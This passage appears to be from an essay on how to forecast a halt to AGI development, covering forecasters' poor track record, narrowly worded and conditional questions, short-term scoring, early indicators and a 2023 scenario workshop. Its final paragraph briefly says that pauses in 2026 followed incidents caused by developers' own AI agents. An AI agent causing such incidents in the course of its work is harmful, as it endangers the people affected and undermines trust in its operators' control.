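Past forecasts about AI have a poor record. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when AI would reach human level, in which experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed. Forecasters also tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they made the forecast, though the data for this are limited. In one tournament on risks to humanity, superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured debate.

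These studies cover the arrival of AGI, its risks, or world politics. The only direct track record for forecasts of a halt comes from a handful of short-term questions about safety pauses, which is far too little evidence to show whether anyone can forecast a halt ten years ahead.

### Better questions

Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by asking narrower questions that specify which work has to stop, who has to stop it, for how long, and who decides whether it has happened. For example, they could ask whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI will all go 90 days before 2029 without any training run above 10²⁶ operations, according to independent evaluators inside the companies. People would be able to agree on the answer, although a yes would not mean that AGI development had ended, because Chinese developers could continue.

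A narrowly worded forecasting question can still miss events that matter. In August 2025, the 72 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power on the deployment* (2025) gave a 10% chance of such a veto over frontier AI before 2028. Ten months later, the government's export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models, without any formal veto.

Forecasts are more useful to decision-makers when their conditions are stated. Sarma and colleagues note that officials can't tell from a bare 20% chance whether anything they do would change it. In Metaculus' *Date AIs Capable of Developing AI Software*, 12 people forecast July 2028 if the United States restricted compute before 2026 and April 2027 if it didn't. The 15-month gap is only a rough estimate of the delay the restriction would cause, because governments might be more likely to restrict compute if AI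 were already advancing fast. The United States did not restrict compute in time, so Metaculus cancelled the first forecast, which will never be scored.

Short-term forecasts can be scored sooner than long-term ones. Ten one-year forecasts can show within a decade whether a forecaster is usually too confident, whereas a single ten-year forecast gives one result at the end. If the yearly chance of a halt stays about the same, forecasters can also combine short forecasts into a long one, as with hazard rates.

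Early indicators help forecasters revise their estimates before the event. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything*, by a former technology chief of Metaculus, describes how the forecast chance of an American recession in 2026 rose from about 25% to 35% when the Strait of Hormuz closed during that year's Iran war. The rise was informative even to people who doubted the original 25%. For a halt to AGI development, useful indicators would include lenders refusing to finance data centres, a bill to ban frontier training passing a committee, and American and Chinese officials discussing inspections.

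Watching only for the route to a halt that seems most likely in advance would be a mistake. In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a workshop in which about 20 forecasters and specialists discussed possible futures for AI. In their scenario of a lasting pause, OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025, close to the real date. Terrorists use a similar model for blackmail in 2026, and the public outcry leads to a treaty, helped by China being at least five years behind. The actual pauses in 2026 followed incidents caused by developers' own agents, and by Amodei's estimate Chinese developers were rarely more than a year behind.
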